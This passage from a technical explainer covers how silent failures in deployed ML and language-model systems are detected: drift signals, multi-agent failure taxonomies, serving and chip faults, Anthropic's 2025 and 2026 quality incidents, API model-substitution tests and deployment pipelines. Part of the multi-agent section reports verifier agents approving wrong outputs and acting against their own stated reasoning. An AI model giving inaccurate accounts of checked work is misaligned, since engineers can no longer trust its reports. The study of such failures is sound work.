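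Pandey judges that standard metrics such as accuracy miss four of these failures entirely and detect the other three only partly or late. In one example, a recommendation system showed users more and more repetitive content. Its accuracy looked good, and the team discovered the problem only after one to two weeks, when they measured the diversity of the outputs.

Pandey's experiments use simulated data, so they are weak evidence for the proposed signals. In one, the outputs narrow from 20 categories to three over five weeks while accuracy stays between 0.86 and 0.88. The diversity score, the number of distinct categories divided by the number of outputs, falls from 0.200 to 0.030. But Pandey chose both the accuracy and the number of categories, so the simulation shows only that a model's outputs can narrow while its accuracy stays steady.

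A second signal in that experiment, entropy, is flawed because the software divides it by its maximum for the categories still in use. The score therefore stays high if the outputs are spread evenly over fewer and fewer categories. It was 0.965 in the first week and 0.973 in the fourth, when only eight categories were left. Dividing by the maximum for all 20 categories would have given about 0.68 in the fourth week and 0.32 in the fifth.

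The signal for early mistakes is more useful. In another simulation, a five-step system identifies a client with a confidence of 0.31, and the next four steps have an average confidence of 0.875. The overall average is 0.76, which looks acceptable. A detector that flags any step with low confidence would stop the run at the first step, if the confidence scores are reliable.

### Finding the type and source of a failure

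Cemri and colleagues developed a list of 14 types of failure by studying *multi-agent systems*, in which several agents with different roles work together. They covered seven such systems and later applied the list to 1,642 traces, using the judge model to label them. The percentages are shares of all the failures found:

| Group | Share | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task description (11.8%) |
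| Coordination between agents | 32.3% | Actions that do not match the agent's reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Checking the work | 23.5% | Incorrect checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

Some of these failures are easy to detect. A counter can catch repeated steps, and a rule can require a test before the run ends, but the test may check too little. When one system wrote a chess program, the agent assigned to check it confirmed that the code compiled but not that the program followed the rules of chess.

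*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses the same list to study agents that diagnose problems. Incorrect checks, in which an agent approves a wrong output, separated failed runs from successful ones better than any other type:

| Model | Failed runs with an incorrect check | Successful runs with one |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 94% | 50% |

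If half the runs fail, a detector that found every incorrect check would be right in about 82% of its alarms for Gemini 3 Flash and 65% for GPT-OSS 120B. A live detector would probably do worse, because recognising an incorrect check requires determining that the approved output was wrong, which is the original problem.

After a failure, engineers also want to know which step caused it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The researchers then tried three ways for a language model to find them:

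- Read the whole log at once and name the agent and the step.
- Read the log one step at a time and stop at the first decisive error.
- Divide the log in half, choose the half that contains the error, and repeat until one step is left.

The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2% for identifying the decisive step. This is enough to suggest where an engineer should start reading, but too low to trigger an automatic repair. Some failures may not have a single decisive step. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for each failure because several causes can interact.

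If a team can replay a failed run, it can test whether a suspected step caused the failure by correcting that step and running the rest again. The replays need simulated tools so that the agent doesn't, for example, issue a real refund twice. The team also needs several replays with and without the correction, because an agent's behaviour varies and it might have succeeded on a second attempt without the correction.

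## Detecting faults in the system that serves the model

A wrong answer or a failed agent run does not always come from the model itself. Suppose the card company's assistant has told customers for months that they have 120 days to dispute a payment, and one Tuesday it starts telling some of them 90. Nobody has retrained the model or edited the policy documents. The cause may be a serving fault, which can arise in several places:

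- Routing software sends a request to a server configured for other work, or to a different model.
- Servers round numbers to fewer digits to save time and memory, and the rounding errors change which token comes out as most probable.
- A compiler, which translates the model's code into instructions for a particular chip, replaces an operation with a faster one that gives a different result.
- A cache, which stores earlier work for reuse, drops part of a conversation.
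- An application changes its settings or its *system prompt*, the standing instructions that it adds to every request.
- A faulty chip computes a wrong number.

In *Ekka*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 70 resolved silent failures in vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source programs for running language models. Of the causes they identified, 30.6% were in the program's general logic, 25.5% in the code or settings for a particular model, 24.5% in low-level routines for the chips and 19.4% in rounding. The most common symptom was text that looked normal but scored worse on benchmarks. In one case, a fault in vLLM lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on a common-sense test by nearly 30% without any error or warning. When asked to total a food order, the model answered $29 in the reference software and $100 in vLLM. Developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found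 the mistake in how the model's layers limited the amount of earlier text they used.

### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. In August 2025, three faults in this system began to lower the quality of Claude's answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, describes them:

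| Fault | Start | Models | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | Short requests went to servers configured for very long ones | Corrected routing, from September 4 |
| Corrupted tokens | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code | Rollback, September 2 |
| Compiler fault | August 26 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The most probable token sometimes disappeared | Rollbacks, September 4 and 12 |

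At first, the misrouting affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent more short requests to the wrong ones. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got a series of worse answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

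The compiler fault sometimes caused the server to drop the most probable token. To choose a token, the server computes a probability for each candidate, keeps the most probable ones and picks one of them at random. The model computed these probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits, so different parts of the calculation could produce different results for which token was the most probable. Anthropic had already noticed the dropped tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround.

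In August 2025, engineers rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper bug. To save time, the server used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and this method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests that the server processes together). The bug also depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Suppose the assistant gives the correct answer, "120", a probability of 0.92, and gives two wrong answers, "90" and "60", probabilities of 0.05 and 0.03. If the server loses "120", it can only return a wrong answer.

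Anthropic's existing checks were benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks by engineers and a canary release to a small group of users. These missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it can still score well on a test that grades only the final result. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

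Anthropic discovered the faults through users' complaints. In early August the complaints looked like normal variation in feedback, but by the end of the month they were frequent and persistent enough for Anthropic to open an investigation. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but engineers did not immediately connect the rise with that day's traffic change. Each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the symptoms together looked like random degradation.

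A fault fixed in one place could continue elsewhere. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the developer Willison quotes Anthropic's report that it rolled back an update for Opus 4.1 on August 28, after 56.5 hours of worse answers. The dates match those of the corrupted tokens, which continued in Sonnet 4 until September 2. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of public notices, described the misrouting as resolved on September 9, but according to the postmortem, the fix did not reach all of Anthropic's own platforms until September 16.

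Anthropic then switched to an exact method of finding the most probable tokens, added tests for unexpected characters before each release, and developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones. It also said it would run quality tests continuously on the live system and build better tools for investigating users' reports.

### Three product changes in 2026

In March and April 2026, users again complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product. This time, the model and the servers that ran it were working properly.

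On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter delays, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the worse results. It reversed the change on April 7 after users complained.

On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when the user came back. Because of a bug, it also deleted reasoning on every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. Users described it as forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff had all failed to catch the bug.

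These checks missed the bug because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed the bug in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10. Tracking how often the servers reused cached text, an ordinary operations metric, might have helped, because the deleted reasoning also stopped that reuse. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

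On April 16, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 words. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss in quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20. The report does not give the size of that evaluation, so readers cannot judge how precise the 3% figure is.

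Anthropic began to investigate complaints in early March, but neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems at first. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, the user Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had begun to edit code without researching first more often than before. Anthropic's report does not confirm all of her claims, but her analysis shows how a log of an agent's actions can reveal a change that benchmark scores don't show.

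Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version and to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever the system prompt changes. It will also give changes that might lower quality a longer trial and release them gradually. Opus 4.7 found the caching bug when engineers gave it the faulty code change and all the related code, while Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic is therefore giving its automated reviewer access to more code.

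### How many questions a small drop requires

Anthropic's evaluations were noisy partly because small drops in accuracy take many questions to detect. Suppose a team tests the old and new versions on separate random questions. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the two accuracies are p₁ and p₂, each version needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

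questions. The difference is squared in the denominator, so detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many questions. Anthropic does not report how much accuracy the misrouted requests lost. If they lost 20 percentage points, from 80% to 60%, the numbers are:

| Situation | Overall accuracy | Questions per version |
|---|---|---|
| All requests get slightly worse | 80% to 77% | 2,900 |
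| 0.8% of requests lose 20 points | 80% to 79.84% | 980,000 |
| 16% of requests lose 20 points | 80% to 76.8% | 2,600 |
| Test covers only the affected requests | 80% to 60% | 80 |

A test of all traffic would have needed nearly a million questions per version to detect the misrouting in early August, but a test of only the affected requests would have needed 80. The team does not know which servers are faulty, so it has to test each group of servers separately. With 50 groups and a Bonferroni correction, it needs about 170 questions per group, or 8,500 in total, plus a reference set of 170 from healthy servers.

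Asking both versions the same questions can further reduce the number needed. Suppose only the old version is right on 4% of the questions, and only the new version is right on 1%. Accuracy still falls by three points, but the team needs about 430 questions instead of 2,900 per version, because questions on which the versions agree no longer add noise. The reduction is smaller if the answers vary a lot from run to run.

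Testing each server group can still miss a routing fault. The long-context servers might have done well on the long requests they were meant for, so the test questions have to include short ones. A simpler detector would log each request's length and the type of server that handled it, then count the mismatches. The count should normally be close to zero, so even a fault that affects 0.8% of requests would stand out. A rule that flags unexpected characters also works well because they are normally rare. If stray Thai characters normally appear in one English answer in 100,000 and a fault raises this to one in 1,000, a sample of 10,000 answers should contain about ten with stray characters instead of almost none.

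OpenAI used checks of this kind when users complained about its coding agent, Codex. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team had no immediate evidence of a problem from its own use or main product metrics. It ran evaluations on each type of hardware. It also fitted models that used the hardware, server cluster and software version behind users' requests to predict whether those users kept using Codex. Both methods pointed to slightly worse performance on some older hardware, which OpenAI removed. A better feedback tool let engineers trace a complaint to the exact machine. The team also found a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer in less than 0.25% of sessions. It found no single large fault that explained the complaints.

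### Why exact comparison is difficult

Instead of grading answers, a team can compare them with those of a trusted copy of the model. The simplest method is to save the answers to a fixed set of prompts and check that later answers match. The team would set the *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, to zero so that the server always picks the most probable token. Even then, the answers can change when nothing is wrong.

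Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, a computer that keeps four significant digits calculates (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 1000, because it rounds away each 0.4, but it calculates 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 1001. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the order of additions in a language model often depends on the batch size, which changes with traffic. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the model then generates every later token from different text.

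Special routines can keep arithmetic operations in the same order whatever the batch size. Repeated runs on the same type of chip with the same software version then match exactly, so any difference points to a fault. This check does not work between different types of chip. The routines are also slower, so exact comparison suits a test server better than live traffic. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56% fall in the speed of a whole batch when one request in it required them.

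### Statistical tests against a trusted copy

A statistical test can allow for this normal variation. The cheapest version uses token probabilities, which some services return along with the text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" many times and record the logarithms of the probabilities for the first token of the answer. They average these for each candidate token and compute

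S = average over tokens of |mean log probability now − mean log probability before|

If the means for three tokens were −0.20, −2.10 and −3.00 before and are −0.25, −1.90 and −3.20 now, S is (0.05 + 0.20 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.15. Randomly reshuffling the old and new responses, as in the MMD test, shows how often chance alone would produce a value this large.

The researchers tested this method on 290 altered versions of five small models, with changes such as extra training or added noise. The method had an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for a test based on 100 algebra questions. Hourly monitoring at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices would cost $0.14 a year with token probabilities and $332 with the algebra questions. A one-letter prompt is enough because most changes to a model alter all of its weights, which changes its response to any prompt. The method can miss a change that affects only later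 tokens, such as a setting that shortens answers. It would also have missed the Claude Code bug that appeared only after an hour of inactivity.

Only 23% of the working *endpoints* (addresses at which a provider offers a model) on the marketplace OpenRouter returned token probabilities. For the rest, a test has to use the text alone. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, adapt MMD to this problem:

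1. Collect about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from the trusted copy, and the same from the service.
2. Measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token.
3. Compute MMD from these similarities.
4. Raise an alarm if the result is larger than 95% of the results from comparing the trusted copy with itself.

"You have 120 days" and "You have 90 days" match in three of four positions if each word is one token. In simulations with 50-token answers, the test detected a median of 77% of changes such as coarser rounding of the weights (*quantization*) or hidden watermarks. With the few samples used, it rarely detected a change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. The test did worse in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), where it detected quantized versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and differences in serving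 software could cause an alarm even when the model was the same.

Short prompts chosen for their sensitivity can make a text test much cheaper. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that looks for prompts whose two most probable first tokens are tied. At temperature zero, the service sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other, but even a small change to the model can break the tie and make it always return the same one. If each token is equally likely, an unchanged model has a 25% chance of giving three identical answers to one such prompt, but only about a 0.1% chance of doing so on each of five prompts. With five prompts and three answers to each, the method reached an AUROC of 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best earlier text-only method reached 0.88 and cost $67.

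Like drift tests, these tests do not show whether a change is harmful, so a team still has to run questions with known answers or use a judge model. Then engineers have to locate the fault. Gu and colleagues do this by comparing the internal values of the suspect software with those of the reference software, one component at a time:

R = (distance of the suspect's values from full-precision values) / (distance of the reference's values from full-precision values)

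Both programs run at low precision, so ordinary rounding gives an R near 1. If rounding moves the reference's values by 0.02 and the suspect's values differ from the reference's by 0.40, R is 0.40 / 0.02 = 20. The fault is probably in the first component after which R stays high. An AI agent matches the components of the two programs, which may have different names and layouts. On a benchmark of real faults, this method found the cause in 80% of first attempts, at about $30 per case.

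### Unannounced changes behind an API

A company that rents a model through an API, an interface for other software, usually cannot inspect the provider's servers. The provider may quantize the model, update its software or substitute another model without notice. The card company can detect such changes with the same tests, using its own earlier samples as the reference. If it buys access through a reseller, it can use the original developer's service as the trusted copy, as *AgentProv* (2026) suggests.

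Several groups have tested commercial services from outside:

| Test | Endpoints tested | Endpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, against the original weights, 2024 | 31 | 11 |
| Chauvin and colleagues, token probabilities over more than four months, 2025 | 189 | 29 |
| Chauvin and colleagues, text over 23 days, 2026 | 53 | 8 |

In the 2024 test, all of Perplexity's endpoints failed. One of its Llama models differed from Meta's original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Liang co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and states that the company did not see the work before publication. Some of the 11 alarms may come from differences in serving software rather than altered models.

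The study of token probabilities found 37 suspected changes across the 29 flagged endpoints, less than one per endpoint per year. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, so nobody has confirmed what changed. One alarm in the 2026 study has a known cause. Together AI's public change log shows that the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one.

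A provider that substitutes another model for only some requests is harder to catch. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with factual questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where even its wrong answers are repeatable. In simulations, the test detected 95% of cases in which another model handled 15% of the traffic. It flagged 7 of 28 real endpoints and raised no false alarms on 16 unchanged ones. With only 16 controls, however, the false alarm rate could be as high as 17%, which could explain more than half of the seven flags.

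A customer should also record any information about the model included with each response. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) mentions the "system_fingerprint" field, which OpenAI provides to help customers track changes. In August 2026, a user reported on OpenAI's forum, in *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, that the response data named GPT-5.5 mini after a request for GPT-5.6, with no notice of a switch. In a similar thread, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, the closing reply, apparently from OpenAI's staff, said that access to some models may be temporarily limited because of account activity. Such fields can reveal a deliberate switch, but not a bug or a faulty chip when the model name is correct.

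### Faulty chips

A chip can also compute a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call *silent data corruption*. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that the permanent chip faults behind it are becoming more common as circuits shrink and chips become more complex. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) notes that error-correcting codes can miss silent data corruption. These codes check whether stored or transmitted bits have changed, so they don't detect that a multiplication gave the wrong result.

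Faulty chips are rare, which makes them almost impossible to find from overall accuracy. Suppose one chip in 10,000 is faulty and each copy of the model runs on eight chips. About 0.08% of copies then contain a faulty chip. If those copies lose 20 percentage points of accuracy, overall accuracy falls by 0.016 percentage points, and detecting this would take about 98 million questions per version. The team can instead run a calculation with a known result on every chip and remove any chip that gets it wrong. This test can still miss a fault that appears only at certain temperatures or under heavy load.

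Software can also check for signs of corruption while the model runs. The easiest sign to detect is an impossible value, such as infinity or NaN ("not a number"). *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a GPU and found that the faults also set values to zero or flipped bits, often several at once. Many of the resulting numbers look ordinary, so a check for impossible values would miss them.

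Repeating part of a calculation can catch some of these errors. *TrainSDC* (2026) does this during training and also checks for unusual jumps in the values that pass between layers. It detected 71% of the artificial faults in one small model and 63% in another, with one false alarm in 1,628 healthy steps. It caught about 42% of faults that changed ten numbers and 82% of those that changed 100,000. A live service could use the same approach, but each repeated calculation adds delay and cost.

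## Building detectors into the deployment pipeline

The card company now has detectors for its data, its models' answers and its servers. It still has to decide where each one runs and who acts on its alarms. Naveed and colleagues divide this work into six stages, which the table applies to a rule on the share of payments that the fraud model blocks:

| Stage | Task | Example | Who usually does it |
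|---|---|---|---|
| Define | Choose signals, reference data and thresholds | The share must stay below 1% | People, with some help from software |
| Observe | Collect the signals | Log every decision | Software that engineers set up |
| Detect | Test the signals | Compute the share each hour | Software |
| Notify | Tell someone | Page the engineer on call | Software |
| Analyze | Find the cause | Compare countries, processors and versions | People |
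| Respond | Change the system | Switch to fixed rules or an older model | Software for blocking outputs, people and software for retraining |

Existing tools support detection and alerts much better than diagnosis and response. Of the 94 sources in the review, 31 report difficulty tracing a fault through a system's components. This is the most frequently reported challenge, but only a few sources offer direct help with it. No source covers a whole system, from data preparation to the effect on customers. A team that buys a monitoring product therefore still has to plan how to diagnose failures and respond to them.

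### One version from release test to rollback

Suppose the company has trained version 8 of the fraud model to replace version 7. In a *shadow deployment*, version 8 scores live payments but the software does not use its scores. In a *canary release*, the software uses version 8 for a small share of payments before using it for the rest.

| Step | Data | Main detectors | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
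| Release test | Past payments with labels | Rule checks on the data, error rates by group | The model team stops the release |
| Shadow deployment | A copy of all live payments | Comparison of served and training features, latency, disagreements with version 7 | Data scientists and the fraud manager |
| Canary release | 1% of live payments | Limits on the share blocked, errors, comparison with version 7 | Software rolls back and pages an engineer |
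| Full traffic | All live payments | Checks on single payments, drift tests, accuracy estimates | Software uses the fallback, engineers investigate |
| Rollback | All live payments, scored by version 7 | The same detectors, with version 7's thresholds | The engineer on call, then the model team |

The release test compares both versions on the same labelled payments, which are at least two months old because of the label delay. A company should repeat the test even if a change leaves the model's weights the same. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends the same sequence for new serving software, coarser rounding and new hardware. Under its scheme, the most serious violations stop a candidate immediately, while milder ones may only restrict its use.

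A shadow deployment tests the candidate on real traffic, which a fixed test set cannot reproduce. Suppose version 7 blocks 3,000 payments a day and version 8 would block 3,200, with 2,600 blocked by both. The company will eventually learn the labels of the 600 payments that only version 8 would block, because version 7 approves them, but it would have to phone the cardholders to learn the labels of the 400 that only version 7 blocks. The shadow scores also provide reference data for drift tests on version 8. With version 7's scores as the reference, a KS test could raise an alarm on the first day only because the model is new.

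With a 1% canary, version 8 handles about 10,000 payments a day, or 420 an hour. The company should assign each card to one version, because otherwise a customer whose payment version 8 blocks might succeed by trying again and reaching version 7. If a fault raises the share of blocked payments from 0.3% to 5%, the number rises from about one an hour to 21, and a rule can detect this within the hour. A loss of accuracy takes much longer to detect. The canary contains about 20 frauds a day. If version 8 catches 60% of them instead of 75%, it misses eight a day instead of five. After a month, that is 240 missed frauds instead of 150, but the last labels arrive two months later. The company can expand the canary based on the fast signals, but it should keep version 7 ready and leave some cards on it for comparison.

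*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov et al., 2026) describes how Meta automates these decisions for thousands of services. Each health check has a metric, a threshold and a list of the release phases it applies to. Most useful thresholds compare the machines that received a change with similar machines that did not, so an evening rush affects both groups and does not cause an alarm. Engineers can switch a check off for the smallest canaries, which produce too little data to judge. When a check fails, most pipelines restore the previous version automatically, and others pause and call an engineer. In both cases, the service's owner receives the check's name, the metric and a dashboard link.

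False alarms were the biggest problem with Meta's system, because they delayed releases and led engineers to ignore later alarms. The company began to label past alarms as right or wrong and let engineers replay a proposed check on 30 days of data, including known incidents. It also improved the default checks, which most owners never change. Within a year, the false positive rate fell from 12.1% to 2.7%. The rate is probably the share of failed checks that were false alarms, because two engineers confirmed it by reviewing 500 failed checks. A team can also reduce false alarms by making its checks too loose, so it should also count missed failures. Meta's default checks cover processor use, memory, crashes and errors, so the owner of a fraud model would have to add a check on the share of payments blocked.

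A company has to decide in advance who or what may promote a version. *AI Application Operations* (2026) describes giving the decision either to a project manager supported by a data scientist or to software that follows agreed service levels. Automatic rollback is easier to justify than automatic promotion, because a mistaken rollback usually wastes only time. For agents, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests rolling back a canary after signs of leaked data or an unusual mix of tool calls.

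Restoring the old model may not be enough if the code that computes its inputs has also changed. Suppose version 8 uses a card's average spending over 30 days, while version 7 used the average of its last 30 payments. If engineers restore version 7 but leave the new feature code running, the model will receive a different average from the one it was trained on, a problem called training-serving skew. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends rolling back the model together with the feature definitions, search indexes and data transformations it depends on. To do this, the company has to record these combinations before a rollback is needed.

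### Checks before and after a decision

A check that runs before a decision can prevent a mistake on that payment, but it holds up every payment. A check that runs later on logs adds no delay and can pool many payments, but it can only limit further harm. The delays here are illustrative:

| Check | When it runs | Delay per payment | Harm it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or impossible values | Before the decision | Under 1 ms | A wrong decision on this payment |
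| Out-of-distribution score | Before the decision | A few ms | A wrong decision on this payment |
| Share of payments blocked | Hourly, on logs | None | Wrong decisions in later hours |
| Served features against training features | Overnight, on logs | None | Wrong decisions from the next day |
| Error rate from labels | After about 60 days | None | Wrong decisions by the current or next version |

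Some harm can be undone. If an hourly check finds that the model approved suspicious payments, the company can still freeze the cards, and a merchant may be able to stop a delivery. But an agent that has deleted a customer's records may be unable to restore them. A team has limited time to run checks before a decision, so it should use that time on actions it cannot undo. False alarms also do more harm before a decision, when they can embarrass an honest customer in a shop, than in the logs, where each takes a few minutes of an analyst's time.

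Checks on language models can add far more delay. *ML-On-Rails* (Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2024) reports that NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA, roughly tripled the delay and cost of a message at the time. A two-second answer would then take about six seconds. Running the same checks afterwards on 1% of answers would add about 2% to the total cost and no delay, but the rest would go unchecked. The company could check answers that promise a refund before sending them, and check a sample of the others afterwards.

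### A wrapper that reports failures as errors

ML-On-Rails is a design for software that surrounds a model and turns suspected silent failures into visible errors. It processes a request in this order:

1. Check that the input meets the model's requirements, such as an image's size and contrast or a text's language and length.
2. Check for a crafted input. The design relies on training with altered examples, either for the model itself or for a separate detector.
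3. Check for an out-of-distribution input, for example by comparing the maximum softmax probability with a threshold.
4. Run the model.
5. Explain the prediction with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to it.
6. Return the result with an HTTP status code.

| Status | Meaning | Error code | Other contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | All checks passed | None | Class, confidence, explanation |
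| 400 | The input does not meet the requirements | INVALID_ATTRIBUTE_TYPE | The faulty field, its value and the expected value |
| 500 | A detector flagged the input | OUT_OF_DISTRIBUTION or ADVERSARIAL_ATTACK_DETECTED | The threshold and the model's confidence |

Both kinds of error message also identify the request and the component that raised the error. Ordinary monitoring counts status codes, so a rise in flagged inputs would appear on existing dashboards. However, status 200 means only that no detector raised an alarm. The service would still return 200 and a low score for a fraudulent payment that resembles the cardholder's usual purchases.

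Abdelkader and colleagues demonstrate the wrapper with MoveReminder, an app that encourages people with type 2 diabetes to move more. A smartwatch sends accelerometer readings to a model, which labels the activity as walking, jogging, sitting, standing, or going up or down stairs. The app sends this label, along with the place, time and weather, to the language model GPT-3.5, which generates a suggestion. In one example, a user is jogging in heavy rain in Adelaide, and GPT-3.5 suggests yoga or another indoor activity.

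If the sensor data are corrupted, the activity model still outputs one of its six labels. The language model then generates a fluent suggestion based on the wrong activity, and no component reports an error. With the wrapper, the out-of-distribution detector flags the corrupted readings and returns status 500 with the code OUT_OF_DISTRIBUTION. The app then notifies the user that something went wrong instead of requesting a suggestion.

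This example shows how an error code can stop a failure from passing between two models, but the paper gives no detection rate, false alarm rate or measured delay for the wrapper. Some corrupted data would also look familiar to the detector. A broken sensor that keeps sending the same reading might resemble a person sitting still, so the app would need a separate rule for frozen values. Other errors start after the sensor check. For example, the Adelaide suggestion describes noon as "early in the morning", although the model had received the correct time.

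The design also divides responsibility between teams. The model's provider knows the training data and can build checks for unfamiliar inputs. The application's engineers know which answers are harmful in their product and can add their own checks, even when they rent the model and cannot inspect it. Abdelkader and colleagues recommend using both kinds of checks, although this takes more resources.

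### What practitioners thought of the wrapper

Abdelkader and colleagues later surveyed 30 practitioners about the design. Nineteen chose silent failure as one of their five main problems with models in production. Respondents could give several answers about how they learn of problems, and 19 chose user feedback, 16 monitoring tools and seven crashes. The researchers recruited a convenience sample through their contacts, LinkedIn, Reddit and mailing lists. Of the 85 people who agreed to take part, 33 finished the survey, and three of the 30 whose answers counted had never deployed a model. People who care about robustness were probably more likely to finish a 25-minute survey on it, so the proportions may not hold for engineers in general.

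Before seeing an example, 80% of respondents agreed that a clear notification system with a set of error codes was essential. Afterwards, only 50% agreed that the codes in the example were effective. The second question was about those particular codes, so many respondents may have liked the idea of error codes but not this version of it. Support for input validation rose from 43% to 70% after the same example.

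Some respondents found the error messages too general to help them fix a problem. One suggestion was to use codes in the 400s for faults in the request and codes in the 500s for faults on the server. The researchers agreed to return 400 for invalid inputs but kept 500 for out-of-distribution inputs. This choice is questionable, because a server that correctly detects an out-of-distribution input has not failed. Many programs also automatically repeat a request after a 500 error, which would only send the same input again. Status 422 would fit better, because it means that a request has the right format but unusable content.

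Other respondents objected to the code ADVERSARIAL_ATTACK_DETECTED because an attacker who sees it learns that a detector recognised the attack. They preferred a general error for the caller and a detailed record in an internal log. The researchers replied that the messages are for engineers, not end users. That reply is adequate only if the application removes the details before it responds. Outsiders who can call the model directly receive the code themselves. The card company should give a thief the same "payment declined" message as anyone else, though he still learns that the payment failed.

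One respondent argued that the check for unfamiliar inputs should come before the model. The diagram in the 2024 paper puts it there, but a check based on the maximum softmax probability needs the model's output, so the model has to run first. The paper suggests the Hellinger distance as an alternative that does not need the model. It measures the difference between two distributions, so it suits a batch of inputs better than a single one. A check on one payment could instead use a rule or a small separate detector. Another respondent asked for a latency test, which is reasonable because SHAP can take longer than the prediction it explains. The card company could compute explanations afterwards, and only for payments that an analyst reviews.

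### Choosing a response

After an alarm, the software can withhold the prediction, replace it or change the model:

| Response | What happens to a payment | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | The model gives no score, and the customer has to confirm the payment in an app | Some customers give up |
| Simpler model or fixed rules | A second system decides | It may depend on the same faulty data |
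| Human review | An analyst decides | There are few analysts |
| Rollback | The previous version decides | It helps only if the new version caused the fault |
| Retraining | A new version decides later | It is slow and needs sound data |

The number of analysts limits how many payments a detector may flag. If it flags 1% of a million daily payments and each analyst can review 160 a day, the company needs about 63 analysts. With ten analysts, it can send only 0.16% of payments to review and needs another fallback for the other flagged payments. The company also has to test each fallback against the failures it is meant to handle. If amounts arrive in cents instead of euros, a simple rule that blocks payments above €1,000 will fail along with the model.

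The best response to a failure depends on its cause. Engineers should repair a broken data feed, move traffic away from a faulty server and roll back a bad release. If fraud has become more common but otherwise looks the same, the team can adjust the model's scores for the new fraud rate. Retraining is better when thieves have permanently changed their methods. Naveed and colleagues propose a catalogue that links each diagnosed cause to an action. The software would at first only recommend the action, later carry it out with human approval, and act without approval only once its choices had proved correct.

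### When automatic retraining makes things worse

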